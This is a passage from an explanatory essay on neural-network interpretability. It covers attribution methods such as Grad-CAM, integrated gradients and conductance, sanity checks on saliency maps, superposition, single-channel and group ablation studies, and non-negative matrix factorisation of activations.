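CAM uses this sum without the constant factor. The score is exact in this layer because only a weighted sum remains. A channel's contributions cannot cancel each other because they all have the sign of w_k. CAM then stretches the 49 scores over the photograph, which shows where the evidence was but not which channels it came from. Olah and his co-authors regard this as a missed opportunity.

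*Grad-CAM* extends the idea to networks that end differently. It averages each channel's gradient over all positions, then multiplies that average by the channel's activation at each position. In the made-up layer, the fur gradients of 0.5 and −0.5 average to zero, so the puppy's head scores 2 instead of 3 and the kitten −1 instead of −2.

Rao and colleagues showed that this averaging can produce errors. They arranged four photographs in a grid, two of them from the same class, and changed each network so that only one of those two could affect the logit. Grad-CAM still highlighted both. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gave no credit to the photograph that couldn't affect the logit, because its gradients were zero.

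GoogLeNet's max-pooling layers pass on only the largest activation in each small window, so in the backward pass that activation receives the whole gradient, which makes maps of positions noisy. The Distill maps therefore depart from pure gradient times activation by sharing the gradient among all the activations in the window, in proportion to their size, and removing the remaining checkerboard pattern. The maps look cleaner, but the scores no longer predict exactly what a small change in the network's activations would do.

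### When units depend on one another

Outside the last layer, a neuron's effect usually depends on other neurons. Two small functions show the errors this causes in the linear score. Each takes the activations x and y of two neurons, and outputs 1 when x = y = 1 and 0 when both neurons are off.

Suppose the output is f = xy, which needs both neurons, and x and y are both 1. The gradient with respect to x equals y, so x scores 1. y also scores 1, and the scores add up to twice the output. *Ablation*, which sets an activation to zero and runs the later layers again, gives the same scores because removing either neuron lowers the output from 1 to 0. A ReLU network does not multiply activations, but it can compute ReLU(x + y − 1), which also needs both neurons and gives the same scores when x = y = 1.

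If f = min(1, x + y) and neurons x and y both equal 1, their sum is 2. A small change in either neuron leaves the sum above 1, so the output stays the same and both gradients are zero. Ablating either neuron alone also changes nothing, because the other keeps the output at 1. Both methods therefore give each neuron a score of zero, although ablating both reduces the output to 0. Real networks could easily contain such cases. For example, GoogLeNet has several detectors for floppy ears, and one may be able to substitute for another.

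*Integrated gradients* avoids both errors by looking at more than one point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed it for pixels. They start from a *baseline*, an input that is meant to carry no information, such as a black image. They then brighten the image in small steps until it becomes the photograph, and compute the gradients at every step. If x is the photograph and x′ the baseline, the score of pixel i is

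IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα,

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. In other words, the score is the total change in the pixel multiplied by the average gradient along the way. In practice, 20 to 300 steps are enough. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called *completeness*.

The same method applies to the two small functions, with both neurons rising together from 0 to 1. For xy, the gradient with respect to each neuron rises steadily from 0 to 1, so its average is ½. For min(1, x + y), the gradient is 1 until both neurons reach ½ and zero after that, so its average is again ½.

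| Method | Scores of x and y for xy | Scores of x and y for min(1, x + y) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Ablating one neuron at a time | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Raising x first, then y | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |

Integrated gradients gets the total right in both cases, but it gives the same scores to two neurons that are both needed as to two that can replace each other. Predicting what happens when x is removed therefore takes more than the scores, and ablating x supplies the missing information. If a neuron has a score of ½, finding that its removal lowers the output by 1 suggests that it depends on a partner, while finding that its removal leaves the output unchanged suggests that it has a substitute.

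### Path dependence

The last row of the table uses a different path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), raising x to 1 while y stays at 0 and then raising y. For xy, x gets a score of 0 because the output stays at 0 until y begins to rise. For min(1, x + y), y gets a score of 0 because raising x already brings the output to its maximum. Raising y first would swap the scores of x and y. All these paths satisfy completeness, so completeness alone does not determine how much credit each neuron deserves. Attribution is *path-dependent* when the scores depend on the path in this way.

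Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight path because it always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. They claimed that no other single path does this, but Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) report in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that Lerma and Lucas have since found others that satisfy all the same axioms, though none is as simple. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics, which averages over every possible order of raising the inputs, also treats such inputs equally. It agrees with integrated gradients on the functions above but not on min(x, y) at x = 1 and y = 3. The straight path gives all the credit to x, which sets the minimum throughout, while Shapley–Shubik gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

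The original paper also made the broader claim that only path methods satisfy a short list of reasonable axioms. It borrowed the supporting theorem from work on sharing the cost of a project, where extra demand can never make the project cheaper, whereas a neural network's output can fall as an input rises. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the claim as stated is false for neural networks, and repaired it by adding another axiom. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that the proofs singling out the straight line all assume a particular class of methods and paths from the start. The axioms, together with the simplicity of the straight line, are a reason to use it if one already wants a path method, but they do not show that a network's decision has one correct division of credit.

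The attribution also depends on the baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that with a black baseline, x_i − x′_i is zero for every black pixel, so a blackbird's feathers get no attribution for "blackbird".

### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended integrated gradients to hidden units. If y is now the activation of a hidden neuron, its *conductance* is

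Cond_y = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (∂y/∂x_i) dα.

The first factor in the integral is the effect of the neuron on the output, and the second is the effect of pixel i on the neuron. As the photograph brightens from black, the neuron's activation changes a little at each step. The total over all pixels is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by the neuron's gradient at that step.

Conductance corrects a common error of gradient times activation. Suppose a neuron has activation y and the later layers compute ReLU(y − 1), so the neuron has no effect until y passes 1. At y = 1.1, the output is 0.1 and the gradient is 1. Gradient times activation gives the neuron a score of 1.1, eleven times the output. Conductance gives it 0.1, because the gradient is zero along most of the path from the baseline. In any layer that the whole computation passes through, the neurons' conductances add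 up to the change in the output from the baseline.

The original code was slow and needed special additions to the software. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that the formula is the same as integrating gradients along a path through the hidden layer, which standard tools can do. Their result also shows that the attribution still depends on the path. The earlier layers determine this path, which is generally not straight. If two ear detectors, x and y, feed min(1, x + y), and x responds to a darker image than y does, x may bring the sum to 1 before y responds and so receive all the credit. The division of credit can therefore depend on how the detectors respond to underexposed photographs, which has little to do with the photograph being explained.

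Dhamdhere and colleagues tested the method on the channels of a GoogLeNet. For each of 100 photographs, they took the ten channels with the highest conductance, ablated them one at a time, and recorded how much the predicted class's logit fell. They then correlated these drops with the scores from four methods.

| Score | Correlation with the effect of ablation |
|---|---|
| Activation alone | 0.07 |
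| Internal influence (the average gradient along the path) | 0.49 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 |

The figure for activation confirms that how strongly a channel responds is almost no guide to its importance, at least among channels that already have high conductance. Gradient times activation did best, but the paper argues that the test favours it, since removing one channel at a time is much like measuring a gradient. The small functions above support that argument, as the two methods make the same mistakes on both. Still, gradient times activation is the better score for predicting the effect of removing a single channel, since it did so most accurately here and also takes less computation.

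In another test the team removed channels one at a time, in order of conductance, until the network changed its label. This took an average of 3.7 of the 5,484 channels, and never more than 16. When the team ranked channels by internal influence instead, removing the top ten changed the label for only 5 of the 100 photographs. A short list can therefore identify channels that the label depends on, even if it omits thousands of small contributions. The paper does not report the same test for gradient times activation.

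The paper compares the methods on a task about whole classes. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell five labels apart using only the channels that scored highest for a class. With five channels, the classifiers were right 69 percent of the time when conductance chose the channels, 57 percent for gradient times activation and 47 percent for activation. With twenty channels, conductance reached 88 percent and gradient times activation 84 percent.

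### Tests of reliability

Olah and his co-authors already knew of evidence against the attribution methods of the time when they published their diagrams. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) compares two networks that read handwritten digits. One takes pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other takes the same values minus 1, with the constants in its first layer adjusted to compensate. Both networks therefore have the same first-layer activations, gradients and predictions. But gradient times input, the pixel version of gradient times activation, produces different maps for them because it multiplies the same gradients by different pixel values.

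Adding a constant to the inputs also changed the maps from integrated gradients when the baseline was an image of zeros, but not when it was the darkest image in the data. When the researchers added a checkerboard image instead, every baseline they tried failed, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps.

This particular problem disappears in the hidden layers, where both networks have the same activations and gradients, and so the same gradient times activation. Zero has a natural meaning in a ReLU layer, namely that the unit's feature was not detected, whereas the meaning of a zero pixel depends on how the image is stored. One could still build a network that adds an arbitrary constant to its hidden activations and subtracts it in the next layer, and its scores would change in the same way.

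Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back, and compared the resulting maps for a photograph of a bird. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients on the way back, still gave nearly the same map after all the trained weights had been replaced.

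Once the top layers were random, the signs of the scores from integrated gradients and gradient times input were almost unrelated to the original signs. The bird was still visible in the maps, however, because both methods multiply by the image. Gradient times activation carries a similar risk, since a position where many detectors are strongly active may stand out on the map whatever the gradients are. A plausible-looking map is therefore weak evidence that the scores are right.

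The tests also have faults. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the randomisation test depend on the images used. On composite images in which only one object determined the label, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) examined another common test, which deletes or blurs the pixels with the highest scores and measures how the prediction changes. This test often barely distinguished real attribution maps from random ones, because the damaged images are unlike any of the training images.

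Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For any class of models as flexible as neural networks, a method that is both complete and linear can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. A method is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of its scores for each model. Integrated gradients is both complete and linear. The scores of ½ and ½ for two functions that react in opposite ways to losing a neuron are a small example of the problem. The proof shows that such failures are possible, not that they are usual in trained networks, but it means that completeness does not guarantee informative scores. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then, where possible, running the model on altered inputs to find out.

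### Is attribution steadier near the output?

Olah and his co-authors answered the doubts of their time by arguing that attribution between neighbouring layers is well founded, since each new activation is essentially a weighted sum of the previous ones. For layers further apart, they said that in their experience scores linking high-level features to the output had been much more consistent than scores for pixels, so they did not think path dependence was the main concern. They gave no measurements to support this, but suggested that diagrams could show readers how much the scores depend on the path.

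Rao and colleagues later tested attribution methods on seven image networks, including GoogLeNet. They joined four photographs of different classes into a grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the photograph of that class. At the pixel level, integrated gradients and gradient times input did little better than chance. Both improved steadily at deeper layers, and at the last convolutional layer they did about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM had looked far better only because researchers normally apply it at that layer.

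A second result from the same study suggests that pixel scores do poorly partly because pixels are so small. In VGG19, an older network, blurring the pixel scores from integrated gradients over a wide area helped them locate the right photograph better than Grad-CAM did at the last layer, apparently because neighbouring errors cancelled out. For gradient times input, blurring helped in VGG19 but not in networks that rescale their activations between layers.

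In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) measured how steady attribution scores are by adding random noise to a photograph 100 times and counting the pixels that ranked among the most important nearly every time or almost never. Almost no pixels were this consistent when integrated gradients or gradient times input was applied at the input pixels. All twelve methods they tested were steadier at the final layer. But a steady score is not necessarily correct. The two steadiest methods at that layer were the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, which in one network produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image and located objects no better than chance.

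A mathematical result explains much of the improvement. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, studied the penultimate layer, where the logit is just a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant:

ℓ = Σ_i w_i · a_i + b.

The gradient of the output with respect to neuron i's activation, a_i, is w_i everywhere, so gradient times activation gives w_i · a_i. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives the same number along any path, because the gradient is constant. Ablation gives it too, because removing the neuron removes exactly that term from the output.

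Fel and his co-authors scored groups of neurons rather than single ones, but the reasoning is the same. They proved that four methods rank the groups in the best possible order by three standard tests: gradient times input, integrated gradients, ablation, and RISE, which switches off random sets of units. In a ResNet-50, the scores from eight methods became more faithful on average from the earlier blocks to the last.

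Despite this agreement, a score at the penultimate layer explains only the final sum, not how the network turned pixels into the activations that enter it. Rao and colleagues object to comparing late-layer maps with pixel maps for the same reason, since explaining only the last step is much easier. The theorem does not apply to mixed4d, the layer in the diagram of the puppy and kitten, because three more modules follow it. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) compared methods layer by layer and found that the best layer depended on the test. When the researchers changed pixels in order of importance, a middle layer did best for almost all the methods. Resistance to small changes in the image was best in later layers, but for two methods it broke down in the last few layers.

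By 2026 the reply had held up fairly well as a comparison between hidden layers and pixels, and some researchers had adopted it as a working rule. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025), for instance, cites the unreliability of pixel scores as a reason to compute attribution at a hidden layer, as the Distill article does. The reply has held up less well as a reason to trust a particular score in the middle of a deep network. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that integrated gradients on hidden units, which took ten passes, did worse in almost all settings than a single backward pass through a version of the model with its nonlinear steps held fixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a survey, notes that different attribution methods can still give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. It recommends using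 them to decide where to look first, but says they are not enough on their own to explain what a network computes.

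## Does a single unit have one meaning, and does the decision depend on it?

Suppose someone explains the label "Labrador retriever" by pointing to the floppy-ear channel. The explanation is right only if the channel responds to floppy ears, not to a mixture of unrelated things, and the label depends on the channel. Researchers test the first condition by comparing the channel's activations with labelled photographs, and the second by removing the channel and seeing which decisions go wrong.

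### Are channels more meaningful than random mixtures?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found early evidence against the idea that single units have special meaning. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they took networks that classify handwritten digits or photographs and collected the images that activated one unit most. These images usually had something in common, such as a round stroke at the bottom of the digit. The team then did the same for random directions, ranking images by a random weighted sum of the layer's activations, and the top images looked just as alike. They concluded that the meaning is in the layer as a whole, and that single units are no more meaningful than random combinations of units.

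However, they judged this by eye from a few top images per direction. The images that score highest on any weighted sum are likely to resemble each other in some way, and a person looking for a common theme will often find one. The paper acknowledges that these images also do not show how the direction behaves on the rest of the data.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human eye with a fixed score. They assembled a set of photographs, called Broden, in which labels mark the pixels belonging to about 1,200 visual concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts and objects. For each channel, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions across the whole set. They enlarged the channel's activation map to the size of the photograph and marked the area above that level. The score for channel k and concept c is then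 the *intersection over union*:

IoU_{k,c} = (pixels in both the channel's area and the concept's area) / (pixels in either),

with both counts added up over the photographs. A channel counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04. This is a lenient threshold, since two areas of equal size reach it when they share about 8 percent of their pixels. Changing it altered the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks that the team compared. For channels that people had found interpretable, raters accepted 71 percent of the method's names in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, and only 37 percent in the first, where Broden has few suitable labels.

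The team could now test the claim about random mixtures. They took the 256 channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and applied a random rotation, so that each new "channel" was a mixture of all the old ones. If f(x) is the layer's output, Q is the rotation and g is the rest of the network, then

g(Qᵀ(Qf(x))) = g(f(x)),

because Qᵀ undoes Q. The rotated layer therefore carries exactly the same information and can support the same predictions. But it matched 80 percent fewer distinct concepts than the original, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. If most directions were equally meaningful, the rotation should have made little difference.

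The score only covers concepts labelled in Broden, so a mixture that detects something unlabelled counts as meaningless. This limitation applies equally to the original channels and does not explain such a large gap. The 2017 result is the better evidence that channels differ from random mixtures, but it does not show that channels are the best directions available. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, searched for meaningful directions instead of drawing them at random, and found some that were more intuitively meaningful than individual neurons.

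### Why a nonlinearity can favour the neuron axes

If a layer only stores numbers for later weighted sums, one can rotate those numbers and rotate the next weights to compensate, and the network's output won't change. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, say that such a layer has no *privileged basis*, meaning that its design doesn't single out any set of directions. The residual stream of a language model is roughly like this.

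ReLU singles out the channel directions because it acts on each channel's activation separately. For example, a layer with two channels might store "ear" as (0.7, 0.7) and "wheel" as (0.7, −0.7). When only a wheel is present, ReLU outputs (0.7, 0). An ear and a wheel at half strength each also add up to (0.7, 0), so later layers receive the same input in both cases. If the layer instead stores "ear" as (1, 0) and "wheel" as (0, 1), ReLU leaves both unchanged. Training may therefore favour features that line up with individual channels.

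*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested this explanation by changing the nonlinearity. In one small network for handwritten digits, the researchers applied a nonlinear function along 48 chosen directions instead of along the axes of the layer's 24 neurons. After training, the activations clustered around the chosen directions rather than the neuron axes. They had not clustered this way before training. Neurons are special, then, because designers apply the nonlinearity to each one separately.

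### Polysemantic units and superposition

Channel 55 of mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and cars, which is puzzling if ReLU favours one meaning per channel. The most influential explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A "feature" here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as redness or a dog's snout.

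The smallest interesting case has three features, A, B and C, in two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks trained to store and recover such features may arrange them as the corners of an equilateral triangle:

A = (1, 0), B = (−½, 0.87), C = (−½, −0.87).

To read a feature back, the network takes the product of the stored numbers with that feature's direction and applies ReLU.

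| Features present | Stored numbers | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−½, 0.87) | −½, 1, −½ | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (½, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the network recovers it perfectly, because ReLU removes the interference with the other two. When two are present, each comes back at half strength, and when all three are present they cancel out. The arrangement is only worthwhile if the features are *sparse*, meaning that each is usually absent. Elhage and colleagues measure how much room feature i gets by

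D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²,

where W_i is the feature's direction and Ŵ_i is the same direction scaled to length 1. In the triangle, each feature gets 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔ of a dimension, and the three shares add up to the two dimensions available. Larger layers have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Neither of the two stored numbers has a single meaning. The first rises with A and falls with both B and C, so on its own it looks polysemantic, although each feature has a definite direction.

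The stored numbers in this example do not pass through a ReLU, so the triangle could point in any direction. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, to see how its tendency to align features with single neurons competes with superposition. One network had five neurons and ten features of decreasing importance. When each feature was present at least half the time, every neuron represented a single feature, and the five least important features were not represented. When features were present 20 to 50 percent of the time, the three most important each had their own neuron, while the next three shared the remaining two. At 5 to 8 percent, all five neurons were polysemantic, and at 4 percent or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. A larger network, which needed its ReLUs to compute absolute values, showed the same shift as features became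 rarer.

In that larger network, many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and some secondary features with small weights. Nearly all of their strongest activations came from the primary feature, while their weaker activations came from a mix of primary and secondary features. So a weak activation in a semantic dictionary may well come from a secondary feature that the picture does not show.

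An idea can take several units to represent without being in superposition. The short note *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) contrasts superposition with composition. A network might represent a green square with one neuron for green and another for square. Each neuron then has a single meaning, and we can divide credit for a decision between them. The network could instead give each of 16 coloured shapes its own on-off pattern across four neurons, as four binary digits can represent 16 numbers. Crediting a decision to one of those four neurons would then be meaningless. Between these extremes, green might correspond to neurons A and B together, and the right unit for an explanation would be their sum.

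It is still uncertain how far this account describes large networks. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, found neurons that respond to several distinct features and treated them as strong evidence of superposition. But a layer could also have such neurons without having more features than neurons, for instance if its features were directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Zhou and colleagues, in their work on sampling images between photographs and optimised pictures, found 100 randomly chosen neurons less interpretable than 100 features learned by a sparse autoencoder. Superposition would predict this result, but the evidence is also indirect. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

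### What happens when one channel is removed?

A channel with a clear meaning may still be irrelevant to the network's decisions. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, looked at units that respond mainly to one class, which researchers had often presented as especially informative. They measured this with a selectivity index,

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

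where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 6 for Labradors and 2 for everything else scores 0.5. The score is 1 if the unit responds only to one class and 0 if it responds equally to all of them. The team then set each unit's activation to zero, a whole channel at a time in convolutional networks, and measured how much the network's error on all test images increased.

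Selective units were no more important than others. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network that classifies small photographs from the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, it was −0.428, so the selective channels tended to matter less. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and later layers showed none. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units, or making images that activate them, might be misleading.

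Their index measures selectivity for classes, not features. A floppy-ear detector that responds to thirty breeds of dog would score much lower than one that responds only to beagles, even if both had equally clear meanings. They state explicitly that they did not test selectivity for features.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment and also recorded how much accuracy fell for each class. One of their networks was an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, and one of its channels responds to beds. Removing this channel lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall channel lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. More than half of the channels in the last convolutional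 layer each lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points when removed.

The two papers seem to disagree because they average over different things. When every class has the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 therefore lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Zhou and colleagues confirmed Morcos and colleagues' finding that removing selective channels does less damage to overall accuracy. They also found that the more selective a channel is, the more its removal lowers accuracy in the worst-affected class.

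Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, since some class will do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by removing random directions instead of channels. The worst-hit classes then lost less accuracy, so the concentrated damage comes from the channels and not just from picking the worst class. The averaging argument is less convincing for CIFAR-10, which they did not test, because a loss of 23 points in one of its ten classes would lower overall accuracy by a noticeable 2.3 points.

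The damage per class is more relevant for explaining a decision. Someone who asks why a photograph was labelled "bedroom" wants to know what the network needs to recognise bedrooms, so it doesn't matter that the bed channel is useless for waterfalls. But the damage per class is an average over many photographs, and the network may have recognised this particular bedroom by its curtains instead of its bed.

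How much a network depends on any one channel also varies with its training. When Zhou and colleagues randomly switched off half of the layer's channels during training, a technique called dropout, the network spread its information about each class over more channels. Removing a single channel then did much less damage, and fewer channels matched a labelled concept.

### Removing several channels together

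Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed sets of channels from VGG-16, a network trained on the same 365 kinds of place. For each class, they used training images to rank the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer by how much damage removing each one alone caused. They then removed the top-ranked channels together and tested the network on new images.

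The four most important channels for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows the network's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from all other places, where guessing gives 50 percent, and at choosing among all 365 classes.

| Channels removed | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
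| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes gave similar results. On average, removing a class's top 20 channels reduced accuracy for that class to 53.0 percent, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. So at this late layer, 20 channels provide most of what the network needs to recognise one kind of place. This is much stronger evidence than high scores for those channels, because the team tested the network both without them and without the others.

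Ranking channels by their individual effects can overlook those that have substitutes. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, addressed this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint reward. Let V(S) be the network's performance when only the channels in the set S work normally. With n channels in total, the value of channel i is

φ_i = (1/n) Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

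where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. In words, it is the average improvement from adding the channel, over every possible selection of the others. Two ear channels that can replace each other, which both score zero when removed one at a time, get a Shapley value of ½ each.

The values add up to the full network's performance, and interchangeable channels get equal values. Computing them exactly would mean testing far too many damaged networks. Ghorbani and Zou instead sampled random orders of removal, stopped once a network was too damaged to work, and concentrated on channels that might belong in the top 100. They removed a channel by fixing its output at its average, so that later layers would still receive inputs of a normal size.

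They applied this to all 17,216 channels before the logits in Inception-v3, a successor to GoogLeNet. Removing the top 10 channels lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 74 to 38 percent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 percent. Removing 20 random channels had no effect. When they ranked channels by conductance instead, they had to remove about twice as many to bring accuracy down to chance. The highest-ranked channels were more often in early layers, where they detect general features, such as white areas or vertical stripes, that many classes depend on. This is one reason the damage is much wider than in the studies of late layers.

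Ghorbani and Zou also ranked channels for a single class, excluding those important to overall accuracy, and again found that only a few channels mattered. For "carousel", removing 20 channels reduced accuracy to 8 percent, while removing 20 chosen by conductance left it at 40 percent. Some channels had large negative values, meaning the network did better without them. In a network that classifies faces by gender, removing such channels raised accuracy on Black women from 54.7 to 81.9 percent.

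All these figures depend on what the researchers substitute for the activations they remove. In CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues found that fixing channels at their average activation did significantly more damage than setting them to zero, even though using the average is meant to be less disruptive.

### Do neurons become more selective in larger models?

Most of these experiments used networks that are tiny by current standards. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied language models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. They ran the same inputs through pairs of separately trained models and looked for MLP neurons that are each other's closest match by the correlation of their activations, which they call *Rosetta neurons*.

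The number of Rosetta neurons grew in proportion to the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls by about 60 percent. Untrained models had few matches and showed no such trend.

The Rosetta neurons also became more selective as models grew. In language models, Dravid and colleagues checked whether a neuron's output weights point towards a small set of words. In vision models, they asked GPT-5.4 whether the 20 images that most activate a neuron show one coherent thing. Both measures rose with model size for Rosetta neurons, while for other neurons the language measure stayed near zero and the vision measure fell. They explain this as competition for space: the most useful features get nearly dedicated neurons, while a growing number of less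 useful ones stay in superposition. Both measures are only proxies for selectivity, and GPT-5.4's judgement has the same weakness as all methods that look only at top images.

In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers compared two neurons from a 6.9-billion-parameter model that both activate on JavaScript, one of them a Rosetta neuron. They used each neuron to pick JavaScript out of a collection of code in several languages. The Rosetta neuron scored 0.98 out of a possible 1. The other scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for a random selection, apparently because it responds to web programming in general. A person who saw only JavaScript among each neuron's strongest examples could easily have given both the same name.

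The team also set all 2,672 Rosetta neurons in a small language model, about 7 percent of its neurons, to zero. This made the model's predictions sharply worse, and much more so than removing the same number of other neurons from the same layers. So, at least in this model, the neurons that are easier to interpret were also more important as a group, though not necessarily each one individually.

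### Easy to name but unimportant, and the reverse

Bau and colleagues (2020) found a similar tendency in VGG-16. Channels that were among the four most important for many classes matched labelled concepts better than channels that were important to only one class or none. One possible reason is that snow and trees are useful for recognising many kinds of place, while a single kind may depend on a pattern that nobody has a word for. An explanation restricted to channels that match labelled concepts well may therefore leave out some that a particular class depends on.

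*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports the opposite case in a language model whose feed-forward layer was designed to be readable. One unit distinguishes function words, such as "the" and "of", from words with more content. Removing its output had almost no effect on the model's predictions. The paper attributes this to redundancy, because training had spread the distinction over many units. The unit's activation is therefore good evidence that the model is using the distinction, though no single unit is necessary for it. The paper recommends measuring the distinction's importance by removing its direction from the whole layer, and so from all the units at once.

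Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* that methods for naming neurons wrongly assume that every neuron has a definite function. Their method first discards neurons whose strongest activations are not much above their usual level. It then proposes names for the rest and tests each name on newly generated images of the thing it describes. For one neuron in an image network, the photographs that activated it most suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Generated images of curly coats activated it strongly 98 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for images of beards. Across a layer of ResNet-50, this rate averaged 86 percent for the method's names and 45 percent for names from the 2017 dissection method. The test checks a name much better than looking at more of the top photographs would, but it doesn't show whether any decision depends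 on the neuron.

Removing units that respond to a class can also improve a model's recognition of that class. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that removing neurons that responded to particular classes of sound changed an audio model's results for those classes more than removing random neurons did. Removing 22 neurons shared by angry and happy speech made the model worse at recognising both. But removing neurons specific to certain genres of music made it better at recognising country and pop, possibly because it had been relying on those neurons too heavily.

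## How does matrix factorisation group the neurons behind one decision?

A puppy's head activates the channels for ears, snouts and fur together, at roughly the same positions. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* therefore treats channels and positions that are active together as one group. Matrix factorisation finds these groups automatically, so a reader might inspect six groups in mixed4d instead of 103,488 neurons.

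### From a cube to a few groups

The program first flattens the activation cube into a table, A. For mixed4d, the table has 196 rows, one per position, and 528 columns, one per channel. It contains every activation but doesn't record which positions are adjacent.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) then approximates the table with a few groups. Each group g has a pattern of 528 channel strengths, C_gc, and a list of 196 position weights, S_pg. None of these numbers may be negative. The activation at position p in channel c is approximately

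A_pc ≈ Σ_g S_pg · C_gc.

The channel pattern determines what the group responds to, and the position weights show where it was active in this photograph. Storing six groups takes 6 × (196 + 528) = 4,344 numbers, about 4 percent of the original.

The program looks for the S and C that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. It is hard to find both at once, but easy to find the best S when C is fixed, and vice versa. As Gillis (2014) explains in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, nearly all programs therefore start from a guess and improve the two in turn. One popular rule for updating the position weights is

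S_pg ← S_pg · (A·Cᵀ)_pg / (S·C·Cᵀ)_pg,

where Cᵀ is C with its rows and columns swapped. The fraction is above 1 if a slightly larger weight would reduce the error, and below 1 if a slightly smaller one would. Since it is never negative, the weights cannot become negative either.

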